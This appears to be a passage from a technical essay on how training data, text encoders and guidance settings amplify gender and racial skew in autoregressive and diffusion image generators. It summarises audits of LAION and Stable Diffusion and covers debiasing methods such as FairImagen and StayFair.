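This is the autoregressive loss, except that the model predicts from the visible tokens instead of the earlier ones. The process also resembles diffusion, with masks instead of noise, and many researchers call it discrete diffusion. Show-o, a unified model from 2024, generates images this way and text one token at a time, using the same transformer for both.

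In the basic version, a token stays fixed once the program has kept it, so early mistakes remain, as they do in next-token models. NVIDIA's *NL Diffusion Image* (2026) describes a token-editing mechanism for revising tokens the model has already filled in. NVIDIA also changed the loss to handle a codebook of about 128,000 entries. Ordinary cross-entropy treats every incorrect entry as equally wrong, even one that decodes to nearly the same patch as the correct entry. The new loss gives some credit for entries close to the correct one.

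Keeping the most probable tokens could make a skew worse. Suppose a model gives short hair a probability of 80% at some position. If the program draws short hair, it will probably keep that token, but if it draws long hair, with a probability of only 20%, it will probably mask the token and draw again. If it redraws every long-haired result once, the share of short hair rises from 80% to 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8, or 96%. Real programs usually add some randomness when choosing which tokens to keep, which weakens the effect, and the redraw also depends on the tokens filled in since. Still, this step alone could make the pictures more skewed than the training data, even if the network has learned the data's proportions perfectly.

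### Three kinds of hybrid

The first kind of combined design uses a language model and a diffusion decoder. The language model reads the prompt and generates a sequence of image tokens, which serve as a plan. The decoder then follows this plan as it denoises random noise into a picture. The language model therefore doesn't have to produce fine texture, and the decoder doesn't have to interpret the prompt by itself. *Cortex Image 1 Preview* describes a related arrangement in NVIDIA's Cosmos3, which joins an autoregressive transformer and a diffusion transformer in one model.

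Either the language model or the decoder can determine a person's apparent gender, depending on how much detail the plan contains. Researchers with access to such a model could test this by decoding one plan 100 times from different noise. If nearly all the pictures showed a man, the language model would have determined the gender, and if the apparent gender varied, the decoder would have.

MAR, a design from 2024, removes the codebook instead, so no detail is lost to rounding. Its transformer produces a vector for each missing position, and a small diffusion network uses that vector to guide it in turning random noise into a continuous token. Training uses the same noise-prediction loss as ordinary diffusion, with the transformer's vector as an extra input. The small network is needed because a transformer trained to predict continuous values directly, with squared error, would output an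 average of the possibilities, like the useless 0.6 in the hair example.

AMD's *Nitro-AR* compares this design with ordinary diffusion unusually directly. AMD built a MAR-style model with 0.3 billion parameters on the same transformer design as its diffusion model, Nitro-E. Both scored 0.66 on GenEval, so the generation method made no difference to prompt-following, at least at this size. Further training of the small diffusion network cut the time per picture by 48% without lowering quality. Counting men and women in pictures from the two models would be a good test of whether the generation method affects skew, provided that AMD trained both on the same images and captions.

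Transfusion, which researchers at Meta introduced in 2024, trains one transformer on both losses:

L = L_text + λ × L_image

L_text is the cross-entropy for the next word piece, L_image is the squared error in the predicted noise, and λ sets the balance between them. During generation, the model writes text token by token until it produces a start-of-image marker. The program then inserts a block of random noise, and the same transformer denoises it over many steps, using the preceding text as context. Each patch in the block can attend to every other patch, while each word can attend only to what comes before it. Because the same weights learn from text and images together, associations from written language can directly affect the pictures, as in Janus.

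### What developers disclose

OpenAI has described the design of its first GPT-4o image generator in general terms. Its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) calls the generator an autoregressive model inside ChatGPT and contrasts it with DALL-E, which it calls a diffusion model. A diffusion decoder might still produce the pixels. A sample picture in OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) shows a whiteboard with the diagram "tokens -> [transformer] -> [diffusion] -> pixels". The diagram's text comes from the picture's prompt, so it is a hint from OpenAI's staff rather than a technical disclosure. The newsletter Interconnects offers a slightly different guess, in which the language model produces a rough image and a diffusion model refines it.

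OpenAI has since become less specific, and neither its *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) nor its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* identifies the type of generator. Version 2.0 added a thinking mode that can search the web and expand a basic prompt before generation, so a language model can again specify details the user left open. Images 2.6, from November 2026, keeps the model names Flare and Sunburst from version 2.5. The shared names suggest continuity, but they are weak evidence that the architecture is the same.

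Google has disclosed even less about how its models produce pixels. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) describes the architecture only as "based on Gemini 3 Pro". The *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* describes that model as a transformer that activates a subset of its parameters for each token. The image model's output limit is stated in tokens, which would fit either an autoregressive generator or a language model that passes its tokens to a diffusion decoder.

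The developers of the main open models have been clearer:

| System | Disclosed design | Still unclear |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o image generation | autoregressive | whether a diffusion decoder produces the pixels |
| ChatGPT Images 2.0 and 2.5 | none in the system cards | the type of generator |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | built on the Gemini 3 Pro transformer | how it produces pixels |
| FLUX.2 | flow matching on latents, guided by a vision-language model | – |
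| Qwen-Image | diffusion transformer on latents, guided by a vision-language model | whether Qwen-Image-2.1 keeps this design |
| HunyuanImage-3.0 | one transformer that predicts text tokens and denoises images | – |

HunyuanImage-3.0 generates text autoregressively and images by denoising, much like Transfusion. Tencent presents it as an autoregressive model, but that label is misleading for image generation, where it belongs with the diffusion models.

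New versions of a model don't always keep the design of earlier ones. Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2.1, from September 2026, has only 7 billion parameters and competes with larger closed models, according to gen-ai.news' *Alibaba's open-weight Qwen-Image-2.1* (2026). Its predecessors used diffusion, so it probably does too, but that isn't proof. The FLUX line is clearer, since FLUX 3 Image Klein still works by repeated denoising.

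## What training data and text encoders pass on to both kinds of model

Both kinds of training push a model to match the proportions in its data, so with perfect training and the same data, an autoregressive model and a diffusion model would show the same mix of people. Let T(y) be a group's share of the training images with caption y, and G(y) its share of the images a model generates when y is the prompt. Unless the autoencoder alters the people,

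G(y) = T(y) for every caption y

The equation holds for each caption separately. Of the engineer images that Seshadri and colleagues examined, 25% show women, but the share is 40% when the caption contains a gender word and 10% when it doesn't. A perfect model would show 25% women if it received all of those captions as prompts, but only 10% if no prompt mentioned gender.

Real models depart from this baseline for several reasons. Many prompts never occur word for word in the training data, so a model has to generalise from similar captions. Its limited capacity may also favour common combinations over rare ones. Developers also shift the shares when they continue training on selected images or use guidance, a sampling setting that strengthens the prompt's influence.

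### Who appears in LAION, and with which captions

LAION-400M, the smaller predecessor of LAION-5B, holds about 400 million images with their alt text, the short description a web page supplies for an image. The pairs come from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Filtering removed duplicates, low-quality entries and pairs whose text and image didn't match according to CLIP. If CLIP favours stereotyped matches, the CLIP filter removes more images of female engineers than of male ones before training starts.

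LAION publishes links to images rather than the images themselves, and images disappear from the web. When Girrbach and colleagues collected the images in September 2022, about 9% were gone. Two models trained on LAION at different times have therefore learned from slightly different pictures.

Girrbach and colleagues annotated every image they could still obtain. A detector found the people, and classifiers labelled their apparent gender and race. They trained the classifiers on examples where three vision-language models mostly agreed. After they dropped people who appeared too small to label, about 200 million remained, in 108 million images.

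The classifier labeled 42% of these people as men and 35% as women, and could not assign the rest to either group. Men were therefore about 55% of those it could assign. This mild skew is far too small to explain a model that draws nine in ten engineers as men. Such strong skews must come from associations between particular words and particular groups of people.

The racial distribution is more lopsided. About 28% of the people received the label White, roughly four times as many as received the next most common label, Black. More than half received no racial label, so White people make up over 56% of those with one. Southeast Asian, Latino and Middle Eastern people each appear in only a small fraction of the images.

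Girrbach and colleagues searched the captions for 63 words related to crime and compared the people in the matching images with those in the full set. In the matching images, the share of men was 57% higher, that of Black people 51% higher, and that of Middle Eastern people 206% higher, or about three times as high. The shares of White and East Asian people were both 22% lower. The pattern was similar in captions with an emotional tone, where 33% of those for men were negative, compared with 21% for women and 40% for Middle Eastern people.

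They also looked for recurring themes in machine-written descriptions of each person. Weapons and the military recurred in descriptions of Middle Eastern men, markets and vegetables in those of Southeast Asian women, and beauty pageants and pregnancy in those of White women. These findings are less secure than the crime and sentiment counts, which use the original captions, because the model that wrote the descriptions may have added associations of its own.

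Girrbach and colleagues cite two earlier audits that compared LAION-400M with its successor of about 2 billion image-text pairs, and both found more bias in the larger set.

### When a model writes the captions

Alt text is often short, vague or irrelevant, so developers now replace much of it with captions from a vision-language model. OpenAI did this for DALL-E 3, and Stability AI's researchers trained Stable Diffusion 3 on an even mix of original and synthetic captions. Training on synthetic captions helps models follow detailed prompts, but it also changes which words they can learn to associate with which people.

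The captions that Girrbach and colleagues generated for their audit show how synthetic captions can differ from alt text. One, for a plain professional headshot, describes a woman with long, straight black hair, a dark blazer and a neutral expression. The original alt text might have given her name and job, but the synthetic caption leaves out her occupation, which isn't visible in the photo. It does state her gender, while other captions in the set refer only to "a person".

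This could increase or reduce the skew. If nearly every caption for a picture of a person states the gender, the network can learn gender from that word and is less likely to associate it with "engineer". But a prompt that doesn't state gender is then unlike most training captions, and the few neutral captions left may come from atypical pictures, such as those of people in helmets or seen from behind.

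The captioning model also has to infer occupations from appearance. Suppose a dataset has 100 photos of doctors, 40 of them women, all labeled as doctors in the original alt text. If the captioning model labels 12 of the women as nurses, 88 photos are still captioned "doctor", and 28 of those show women. The share of women among photos captioned "doctor" has dropped from 40% to 32%, though the photos haven't changed. A text-to-image model that fits the new captions perfectly would reproduce the 32%, and comparing its output with those captions would show no amplification.

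Seshadri and colleagues suggest that rewriting captions to resemble the prompts people use might reduce amplification, but they did not test the idea. The longer captions now in use mostly resemble prompts less, since typical test prompts have only a few words.

### How much amplification survives a fair comparison

Seshadri and colleagues' argument about Stable Diffusion centres on the mismatch between short prompts and detailed captions. They chose 62 occupations and wrote four neutral prompts for each, such as "A photo of the face of a/an [occupation]". The model generated 500 pictures for each prompt and occupation. They first compared these with 500 random training examples per occupation whose captions named the occupation. In this comparison, Stable Diffusion 1.4 amplified the imbalance in its training data by 12.57 percentage points on average.

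The captions were very different from the prompts, however. Nearly 60% of the captions stated the person's gender, and others included clues such as a beard or an outfit. Some described a different job from the one in the prompt. For example, captions with "president" referred to the heads of companies, trade associations and a basketball team, while the prompt produced images of what looked like national leaders, often American ones.

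Seshadri and colleagues made two corrections. They removed captions with explicit gender words, and they replaced the random captions with the 500 most similar to the prompt. To find these, they used Sentence-BERT, a network that turns sentences into vectors that lie close together when the sentences have similar meanings. The average similarity between captions and prompts rose from 0.385 to 0.704, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. The table shows the amplification that remained after these corrections, in percentage points.

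| Training captions used for comparison | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Random captions that contain the occupation | 12.57 | 12.07 |
| Without gender words | 8.66 | 7.97 |
| Most similar to the prompt | 6.76 | 6.01 |
| Most similar and without gender words | 4.35 | 3.59 |

Together, the corrections removed about two thirds of the apparent amplification. Version 1.5 had extra training on a subset of images chosen for quality, but its figures are slightly lower than version 1.4's, so the selection did not add to the gender skew in these occupations.

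A final test removed the mismatch altogether by using the training captions themselves as prompts, and amplification fell to 0.68 points. Much of this agreement between the pictures and the training data is trivial, because when a caption stated a gender, the picture matched it 98.4% of the time. For captions without gender words, amplification was 2.05 points. This figure is more informative, although the model had trained on these captions and might do better with them than with new text of the same kind.

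The amplification that remains after both corrections depends heavily on the prompt's wording. It was 1.11 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero, for "A photo of the face of" an occupation, but 8.72 points for "A portrait photo of". The same model drew attorneys mostly as men for "A portrait photo of an attorney" and mostly as women for "A photo of an attorney at work", so an audit that used only one template could find a skew toward either gender.

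The correction is a persuasive explanation of where the skew comes from, but it doesn't make the pictures any less skewed. It also risks choosing the comparison that makes the gap disappear, because the captions most similar to a prompt may be more stereotyped than the rest for reasons unrelated to the prompt. Sentence-BERT has learned associations too, and might rank a caption about a male engineer as closer to "engineer" than one about a female engineer. Seshadri and colleagues acknowledge this, and chose Sentence-BERT over CLIP to avoid bringing in the biases of Stable Diffusion's own text encoder.

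### Predicting a model's skew from its data

Occupations are a small part of what people ask for. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025), an earlier study led by Girrbach, used 3,217 neutral prompts that also covered everyday activities, objects and settings, and analysed about 2.3 million pictures from five diffusion models. The models showed traditional gender roles outside work too, mostly placing women in caring and household scenes and men in technical or physical ones. This shows how widespread the pattern is among diffusion models, but an autoregressive model might do differently on the same prompts.

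The later audit of LAION-400M connects such skews to training data. Girrbach and colleagues took thousands of words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", and measured the share of women in the LAION images whose captions contained each word, excluding images that showed both men and women. They then had Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4 generate pictures from the prompt "A picture of a" followed by the word, aiming for 100 usable pictures each, and plotted the share of women in the outputs against the share in the data.

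The two shares had a correlation of 0.80 for both models. A straight-line fit accounted for 64% of the variation in version 1.1's outputs and 63% in version 1.4's. A count of training images therefore predicts the skew in outputs fairly well. If a word mostly accompanies images of women in the training data, the model will usually generate images of women for it.

This measure, R², can't show whether a model amplifies its data. Suppose a model doubled every distance from an even split, so that words with 40%, 30% and 60% women in the data came out at 30%, 10% and 70%. All the points would lie exactly on a line, so R² would be 1 despite the amplification. The two studies' results are compatible because Seshadri and colleagues measured the size of the gap, while Girrbach and colleagues measured how well the data predict which words skew and by how much relative to one another.

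The model itself doesn't account for all of the remaining third. Both versions of Stable Diffusion trained on parts of LAION-5B, so LAION-400M only approximates their data. The data shares also include captions with gender words, the mismatch that Seshadri and colleagues corrected for. A word can also pick up gender indirectly from other words it often appears with. Replacing the line with a curve improved the prediction by only one to three points. Girrbach and colleagues could not reach a conclusion about race because too few captions combined the chosen words with people who weren't White.

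They ran the same test on CLIP models trained directly on LAION-400M. For each word, they measured whether its vector was closer on average to pictures of women or of men. The data accounted for 57 to 71% of the variation in one CLIP model, depending on which pictures they measured with, and results were similar across 12 models. This matters for image generators because many process prompts with CLIP.

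### What the text encoder adds

Most image generators use a text encoder that someone else has trained, usually without training it further. OpenAI trained CLIP on pairs of images and captions that it never published. OpenCLIP, an open reproduction, includes versions trained on LAION. T5 was trained on web text alone. Newer systems use large language models, some of which were also trained on images. Each encoder passes on associations from data that the image generator itself may never have been trained on.

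A fixed text encoder can contribute to bias when the generator has few examples of a caption to learn from. If the vector for "engineer" lies closer to "male engineer" than to "female engineer", and the training data contain few gender-neutral examples, the generator will probably treat "engineer" more like "male engineer". A perfect generator could still learn the correct proportions of men and women for each caption, however the vectors are arranged, as long as the encoder gives every caption a different one.

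Wu, Nakashima and Garcia (2023), in *Stable Diffusion Exposed*, looked for this tendency at each stage of generation. They took captions that mentioned a "person" and made two copies of each, replacing that word with "woman" in one and "man" in the other. All three versions started from the same random noise, so only that word differed. They measured how similar the neutral version was to each of the others in the encoder's output, the finished latent and the picture. The table gives their results for 418 captions, with pictures compared by their CLIP image features. A value of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction.

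| Model | Prompt vector: woman / man | Latent: woman / man | Picture: woman / man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.909 / 0.931 | 0.770 / 0.798 | 0.794 / 0.808 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 0.980 / 0.982 | 0.767 / 0.790 | 0.797 / 0.817 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.980 / 0.982 | 0.755 / 0.782 | 0.805 / 0.820 |

The neutral version was closer to the male one at every stage in all three models, so the tendency is present before the generator starts. But the encoder doesn't seem to determine how strong it becomes. With distance measured as 1 minus similarity, the neutral prompt was 32% farther from the female prompt than from the male one in version 1.4, which uses CLIP, but only about 11% farther in versions 2.0 and 2.1, which use OpenCLIP. For the latents, the figures were 14%, 11% and 12% respectively. The tendency was therefore much weaker in OpenCLIP than in CLIP but only slightly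 weaker in the resulting latents, which suggests that the image generator contributes a good part of it. This evidence is indirect, since the versions also differ in their training and the two encoders arrange their vectors differently.

The effect extended to objects the prompt didn't mention. Wu and colleagues found that objects named in a caption appeared about equally often for men and women, but the objects the model added differed. The added objects in the neutral pictures resembled those in the men's pictures more closely than those in the women's. A text encoder or generator that treats "person" as "man" can therefore affect the setting as well as the figure. These similarity scores can't be converted into a percentage of men.

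No comparable tracing experiment has shown whether T5 or a language-model encoder has the same bias. T5 was trained only on text, so any visual stereotype must come from the generator's training, but T5 could still place "nurse" near "she" because of how people write about nurses.

### Changing the prompt's vector

If part of the skew passes through the prompt's vector, changing that vector should change who appears. Fu, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *FairImagen*, do this without retraining anything. They start with a small set of prompts that name a group, such as one about a lady at a computer, and run them through the encoder. Then they look for a set of directions, P, that keeps as much of the variation between prompts as possible but as little as possible of what separates the groups. P minimises

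−Tr(PᵀΣP) + λ‖BP‖²

where Σ describes how the prompt vectors vary and each row of B represents the direction of one group. The first term rewards directions that preserve meaning, the second penalises those that reveal the group, and λ sets the balance.

A prompt vector might, for example, have two numbers, (3, 2), where the second separates men from women. The projection turns it into (3, 0). Projection alone can produce people with an ambiguous appearance, such as a man with feminine features, so the program then adds a random amount along the group direction. The vector might become (3, 1.5) for one picture and (3, −1.5) for the next.

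Fu and colleagues tested the method on Stable Diffusion 3 with 100 professions and 12 pictures for each. Their fairness score is 1 for equal shares and 0 when only one group appears. With two genders, it equals 1 minus RD, so it converts directly into the average share of whichever gender dominates a prompt:

| Method | Gender fairness | Average share of the dominant gender |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.167 | 92% |
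| Adding a request to avoid gender bias | 0.292 | 85% |
| FairImagen | 0.560 | 72% |
| Naming a gender in each prompt, in equal numbers | 0.732 | 63% |

With only 12 pictures per prompt, even a generator with no skew would average about 0.77 on this scale. FairImagen closed roughly two thirds of the gap to that level. Scores for how well pictures matched their prompts fell slightly, from 0.785 to 0.771, as did those for visual quality, from 0.574 to 0.541. The race score improved less, from 0.193 to 0.389. When the method handled both gender and race at once, gender reached 0.537 and race only 0.320. Versions that used T5 or OpenCLIP instead of CLIP gave nearly the same gender result, 0.572 and 0.573.

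The experiment shows that the prompt's vector can control gender, and that a correction there needs no access to the training data. It does not show that the encoder caused most of the original skew. The random step works much like randomly adding "man" or "woman" to the prompt, and fairness rose as Fu and colleagues increased its strength. That would correct a skew from any source, including one that arose entirely in the image generator. The similar results with different encoders are consistent with this explanation. The correction also left some expected associations in place, and pictures for "the Pope" and "the King of France" were still mostly male.

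Other developers retrain the text encoder. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues, 2026) tests how well one such correction works when the wording of the prompt changes. A language model writes prompts word by word without mentioning gender. As each prompt grows, small classifiers inside the diffusion model estimate how likely the pictures are to show men, and the program keeps the wordings that score highest and still read naturally.

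The retrained version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 showed 49% men on average with ordinary prompts about occupations, and 76% with the prompts found by the search. The original model showed 53% and 91%. The averages for ordinary prompts may understate the bias, because opposite skews in different occupations can cancel out. The search was designed to find the worst case, and Plitsis and colleagues had to discard about a fifth of its prompts because they revealed a gender. Even so, the retraining clearly hadn't removed the associations that less familiar wordings activate.

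Small additions to a prompt were often enough to change the shares of men and women. In the original model, "with intense focus" raised the share of men among scientists from 65% to 95%. A doctor with compassionate eyes and a warm smile came out as a woman 85% of the time. Words about technology, music and thinking tended to produce men, and words about crafts, books and feelings tended to produce women. Seshadri and colleagues found the same kind of information in detailed captions, where an activity or an outfit can indicate gender without naming it. Software that expands short prompts can therefore change the shares without adding any gender words.

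### Encoders differ between the two families

An encoder's influence would matter less for comparing designs if autoregressive and diffusion models used the same ones. Often they don't.

| Model | Family | What processes the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | diffusion | CLIP |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | diffusion | OpenCLIP |
| Imagen | diffusion | T5 |
| Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1-dev | diffusion | CLIP and T5 together |
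| FLUX.2, Qwen-Image | diffusion | a vision-language model |
| DALL-E (2021), Lumina-mGPT 2.0 | autoregressive | the image transformer itself, with no pretrained encoder |
| Parti | autoregressive | its own encoder, pretrained on text |
| LlamaGen, Infinity | autoregressive | T5 or a variant of it |
| Janus-Pro | autoregressive | the language model that also generates the image tokens |

Among the models listed here, CLIP is common in the diffusion models and absent from the autoregressive ones, and some autoregressive models, but no diffusion models, work without a pretrained encoder. Comparing Stable Diffusion 1 with the original DALL-E therefore means comparing different encoders, training data and generation methods. T5 provides the best overlap because both Infinity and Imagen use it, although they were trained on different images. In Janus-Pro, the encoder can't be separated from the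 generator.

Differences among diffusion models show how much these other factors can matter. *T2IBias* (Sufian, Distante and colleagues, 2025) used five diffusion models to generate 100 pictures for each of ten professions, which nine people from varied backgrounds then labelled. Alibaba's Qwen-Image drew East Asian people in 95 to 99% of the pictures for every profession except politicians, who were 98% White. SDXL drew White people in 76 to 95%. Both are latent diffusion models, so diffusion itself can't explain the contrast. Their training images and encoders both differ, and the study can't separate their effects.

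Stable Diffusion 3 would allow a cleaner test of the text encoder's effect. During training, its developers randomly switched off each of its three text encoders, two of the CLIP type and one T5, so the model can work with any of them missing. Researchers could generate images from the same neutral prompts with only the CLIP encoders and then with only T5, and count the men and women in each set. The generator, its training data and the starting noise would stay the same, so any consistent difference in the shares of men and women would come from the encoders.

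## How sampling settings change the share of the majority group

Two people can give the same model the same prompt and get different proportions of men and women if they use different sampling settings. These settings can be changed without retraining the model, and they control how strongly the program steers an image towards the prompt, how many steps it takes and how much randomness it allows.

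### Guidance in diffusion models

Guidance is the setting that researchers have studied most closely for its effect on group shares. Early versions steered a diffusion model with a separate classifier trained on noisy images. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022) removed the need for the classifier by training a single network to work both with and without a condition. In a text-to-image model, the training program replaces some of the captions with an empty one, the null prompt. To generate a picture, the program then runs the network twice at each step, once with the user's prompt y and once with the null prompt ∅, and exaggerates the difference between the two noise predictions:

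ε̂ = ε(x_t, ∅) + w × [ε(x_t, y) − ε(x_t, ∅)]

At w = 0 the program ignores the prompt, at w = 1 it uses the prompted prediction unchanged, and at higher values it moves past that prediction, further from the unprompted one. If the predicted noise for one number is 0.15 without the prompt and 0.25 with it, w = 3 gives 0.15 + 3 × (0.25 − 0.15) = 0.45.

Predicted noise is a rescaled gradient of log probability with its sign reversed, so combining noise predictions also combines gradients. The guided prediction follows the gradient of

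log p(x_t) + w × [log p(x_t | y) − log p(x_t)] = log [p(x_t | y)^w / p(x_t)^(w−1)]

By Bayes' rule, the ratio p(x_t | y) / p(x_t) is proportional to p(y | x_t), the probability of the prompt given the image. Guidance therefore favours images that make the prompt more probable. If "engineer" is more probable under the model given an image of a man in a hard hat than given one of a woman in a hard hat, guidance raises the share of men, even though the prompt doesn't mention gender.

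Users accept less variety to get better-looking pictures that match their prompts more closely. The default guidance scale w is 7.5 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 7.0 for Stable Diffusion 3 and 4.0 for the version of FLUX.2 that Kim and colleagues tested, so most people use these models well above w = 1.

### Guidance in autoregressive models

*Make-A-Scene* (2022) applied the same idea to the scores that a transformer gives to the possible next tokens. The program runs two streams, one with the prompt and one with an empty text, and combines their scores:

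s = s(∅) + w × [s(y) − s(∅)]

It draws one token from the combined scores and adds it to both streams. Scores are log probabilities up to a constant, so the guided probability of a token z is

p_w(z) ∝ p(z | earlier tokens, y)^w / p(z | earlier tokens)^(w−1)

*Progress by Pieces* (2025) derives an expression with the same form as the one for diffusion, but with a single token in place of a whole noisy image. Yu and colleagues found that guidance in Parti clearly improved how well pictures matched their prompts, especially difficult prompts.

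Papers number the guidance scale differently. In *Demystifying Classifier-Free Guidance for Auto-Regressive Image Generation*, Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2026) use a scale λ where 0 means no added guidance, so λ = 2 is equivalent to w = 3. Comparing two models "at a guidance scale of 3" without checking the formula could therefore mean comparing different guidance strengths.

Guidance also seems to prevent a fault specific to autoregressive models. Zhou and colleagues had LlamaGen, Lumina-mGPT 2.0 and Emu3 pick the highest-scoring token at every position. Without guidance, the pictures were almost a single flat colour. Because training images contain large plain areas, the highest-scoring token was usually a repeat of an earlier one, with or without the prompt. The information about texture was mostly in the difference between the scores with the prompt and those without it, which guidance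 enlarges. Turning guidance off to reduce skew could therefore damage the pictures.

### A worked example

Suppose that 70% of a model's pictures for a role show men at w = 1, and that half of its pictures for the null prompt do. If the guidance formula applied directly to the group shares, the two groups would have the following weights at w = 3:

men: 0.7³ / 0.5² = 1.372

women: 0.3³ / 0.5² = 0.108

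Dividing by their sum gives 92.7% men and 7.3% women, so a 70:30 split becomes about 93:7.

The null prompt's shares affect the result because they appear in the denominator. If 60% of the pictures generated without a prompt show women, the weights for the role with 70% men are 0.7³ / 0.4² = 2.144 for men and 0.3³ / 0.6² = 0.075 for women, and men reach about 97%. For a role with 70% women, the weights are 0.7³ / 0.6² = 0.953 for women and 0.3³ / 0.4² = 0.169 for men, which gives about 85% women, 12 points less than the men's share in the first role.

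The next table extends the calculation to other scales. In its last three rows, 60% of the promptless pictures show women.

| Role at w = 1 | Promptless pictures | w = 2 | w = 3 | w = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% men | balanced | 84% men | 93% men | 99% men |
| 70% men | 60% women | 89% men | 97% men | 99.7% men |
| 70% women | 60% women | 78% women | 85% women | 93% women |
| 55% women | 60% women | 50% women | 45% women | 35% women |

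In the last row, guidance reverses the majority. Before guidance, pictures of the role show slightly more women than men, but a smaller share of women than pictures generated with no prompt, so the model associates being male with the role. Guidance exaggerates the difference between the prompted and promptless shares, and it leaves a group's share unchanged only when the two are equal.

### How real samplers depart from the formula

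The example treats each group as a single item, but pictures within a group differ in how strongly they suggest the prompt. A group with a few very typical pictures can gain more than its average strength would imply. Kim and colleagues prove that if this strength has the same distribution in all groups, the target distribution keeps its group shares at every scale.

Diffusion programs also don't sample exactly from the target distribution. Guidance combines the prompted and promptless distributions separately at each noise level, which gives a different result from combining them once for clean images and then adding noise. *What does guidance do?* (2024) analyses the discrepancy for a mixture of two bell curves. *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* (2024) tested two clusters with an exact denoiser, to rule out errors from a trained network. Neither DDIM nor the sampler that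 adds fresh noise produced the target distribution. In a simpler case with one bell curve, the two samplers also produced different distributions from each other.

In *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026) solved a simplified case exactly. In this case, pictures without a prompt form one broad cloud, and pictures with a prompt form several clusters. Guidance pushes each cluster away from the centre, which exaggerates its features. It also concentrates the pictures around the one that the program would generate if the starting noise were all zeros. This concentration has a limit, so variety shrinks but doesn't disappear.

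In a one-dimensional version with two well-separated clusters of 70% and 30%, their solution gives a split of about 82:18 at w = 3 and 92:8 at w = 7.5. The formula above gives 93:7 and 99.8:0.2, respectively. The larger group still gains share because the zero-noise picture belongs to it, but it gains much less than the formula predicts. Pfrommer and colleagues observed both effects in large pretrained image models, but they didn't count men and women.

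An autoregressive program draws each token from exactly the guided probabilities. The worked example is exact if a single token, with one option for each gender, determines the person's gender. It is only approximate if the choice is spread over many tokens, because the program rescales the probabilities to add up to 1 at every position, and the rescaling depends on the tokens drawn so far.

### Measuring the effect of guidance

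Kim and colleagues divide a model's total bias into two parts. With Q_w for a group's share at guidance scale w, Q_ref for its share at a reference scale and T for the target,

Q_w − T = (Q_w − Q_ref) + (Q_ref − T)

Guidance bias is the change in a group's share between the reference guidance scale, which is w = 1 for an ordinary model, and the scale in use. Model bias is the difference between the group's share at the reference scale and its target share, so it doesn't depend on the scale in use. If the target is 50% men and a model generates 70% men at w = 1 and 90% at w = 4, it has 20 points of model bias and, at w = 4, 20 points of guidance bias.

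They first tested guidance on a small model whose training data they controlled completely. Handwritten digits stood for occupations and red or green ink for gender, with the share of red rising from 20% to 80% across the digits. At a guidance scale of w = 1, the generated shares were about 2 percentage points from those in the training data. The gap widened as the scale increased, with about two thirds of the change coming between the two lowest scales. Guidance therefore caused most of the bias amplification in this model. It also determined the direction of the shift, since the shares moved the opposite way when they steered one diffusion model with a separate classifier trained on reversed colours.

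They then generated portraits for 33 occupations with Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.2. For each occupation, they used five guidance scales and three random seeds, with 100 pictures for each combination of scale and seed. They measured guidance bias as the difference between the highest and lowest share of women across the scales. In FLUX.2, tested from w = 1 to w = 5, this difference averaged 15.9 percentage points. At the scale where each occupation was furthest from an even split, the share of women differed from 50% by an average of 44.3 points, so the dominant gender made up about 94% of the pictures.

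The effect differed between male and female majorities. Kim and colleagues used US workforce statistics to identify the majority gender in 25 of the occupations, then checked whether a high guidance scale increased that gender's share. They used four prompt templates per occupation, which gave 100 combinations of occupation and template for each model.

| | Stable Diffusion 3 | FLUX.2 |
|---|---|---|
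| Male-majority cases in which guidance raised the share of men | 75.0% | 96.2% |
| Female-majority cases in which guidance raised the share of women | 70.8% | 39.6% |
| Average rise in those male-majority cases | 8.4 points | 18.2 points |
| Average rise in those female-majority cases | 5.2 points | 13.1 points |
| Share of women at which guidance had no effect | 61% | 63% |

The last row suggests a reason. In the worked example, guidance has no effect on a role whose share of women equals the share in pictures generated without a prompt. Kim and colleagues infer that both models produce mostly women without a prompt, so guidance lowers the share of women even in a role where it is 55%. An attempt to balance the training data could have caused this, and would then have strengthened male majorities at the guidance scales people use. This is a guess, because neither model's training data is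 public. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, which was trained on LAION, the share of women at which guidance had no effect was below 50%.

Their explanation is more convincing because they also changed the null prompt instead of relying only on a fitted curve. Shifting the prompt towards "male" moved the crossing point to 52% in Stable Diffusion 3 and 50% in FLUX.2. The difference between the effects on either side of the crossing point fell from 3.8 points to 0.3 in Stable Diffusion 3 and from 8.2 to 4.7 in FLUX.2.

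### Correcting the null prompt

Their method, StayFair, uses this change as a remedy. It subtracts the text encoder's vector for "female" from its vector for "male", or for another pair of opposing attributes, and scales the difference to a standard length. It then adds a multiple of this direction to the null prompt's vector:

E(∅_y) = E(∅) + α × [E(male) − E(female)] / ‖E(male) − E(female)‖

A positive α makes the promptless prediction more male. Guidance pushes away from that prediction, so the finished pictures become more female. The program searches for the α that keeps the shares for a particular prompt as constant as possible across guidance scales. In the worked example, the role has 70% men, and the ideal null prompt would also show 70% men. The formula then gives 0.7³ / 0.7² = 0.7 for men and 0.3 for women, so guidance leaves the split unchanged while still strengthening everything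 else about the role.

In FLUX.2, StayFair cut the average range from 15.9 to 8.4 points, and the deviation from an even split at the worst scale from 44.3 to 36.0 points. At that scale, 86% of the pictures still show the dominant gender. The prompt-matching score barely changed, from 28.18 to 28.17. Some of the remaining range is probably sampling error, since the highest and lowest of five independent batches of 100 pictures would differ by about 7 points even if the true share stayed at 90%. StayFair keeps a model's skew from growing with the guidance scale, but most of the skew in FLUX.2 was present without guidance.

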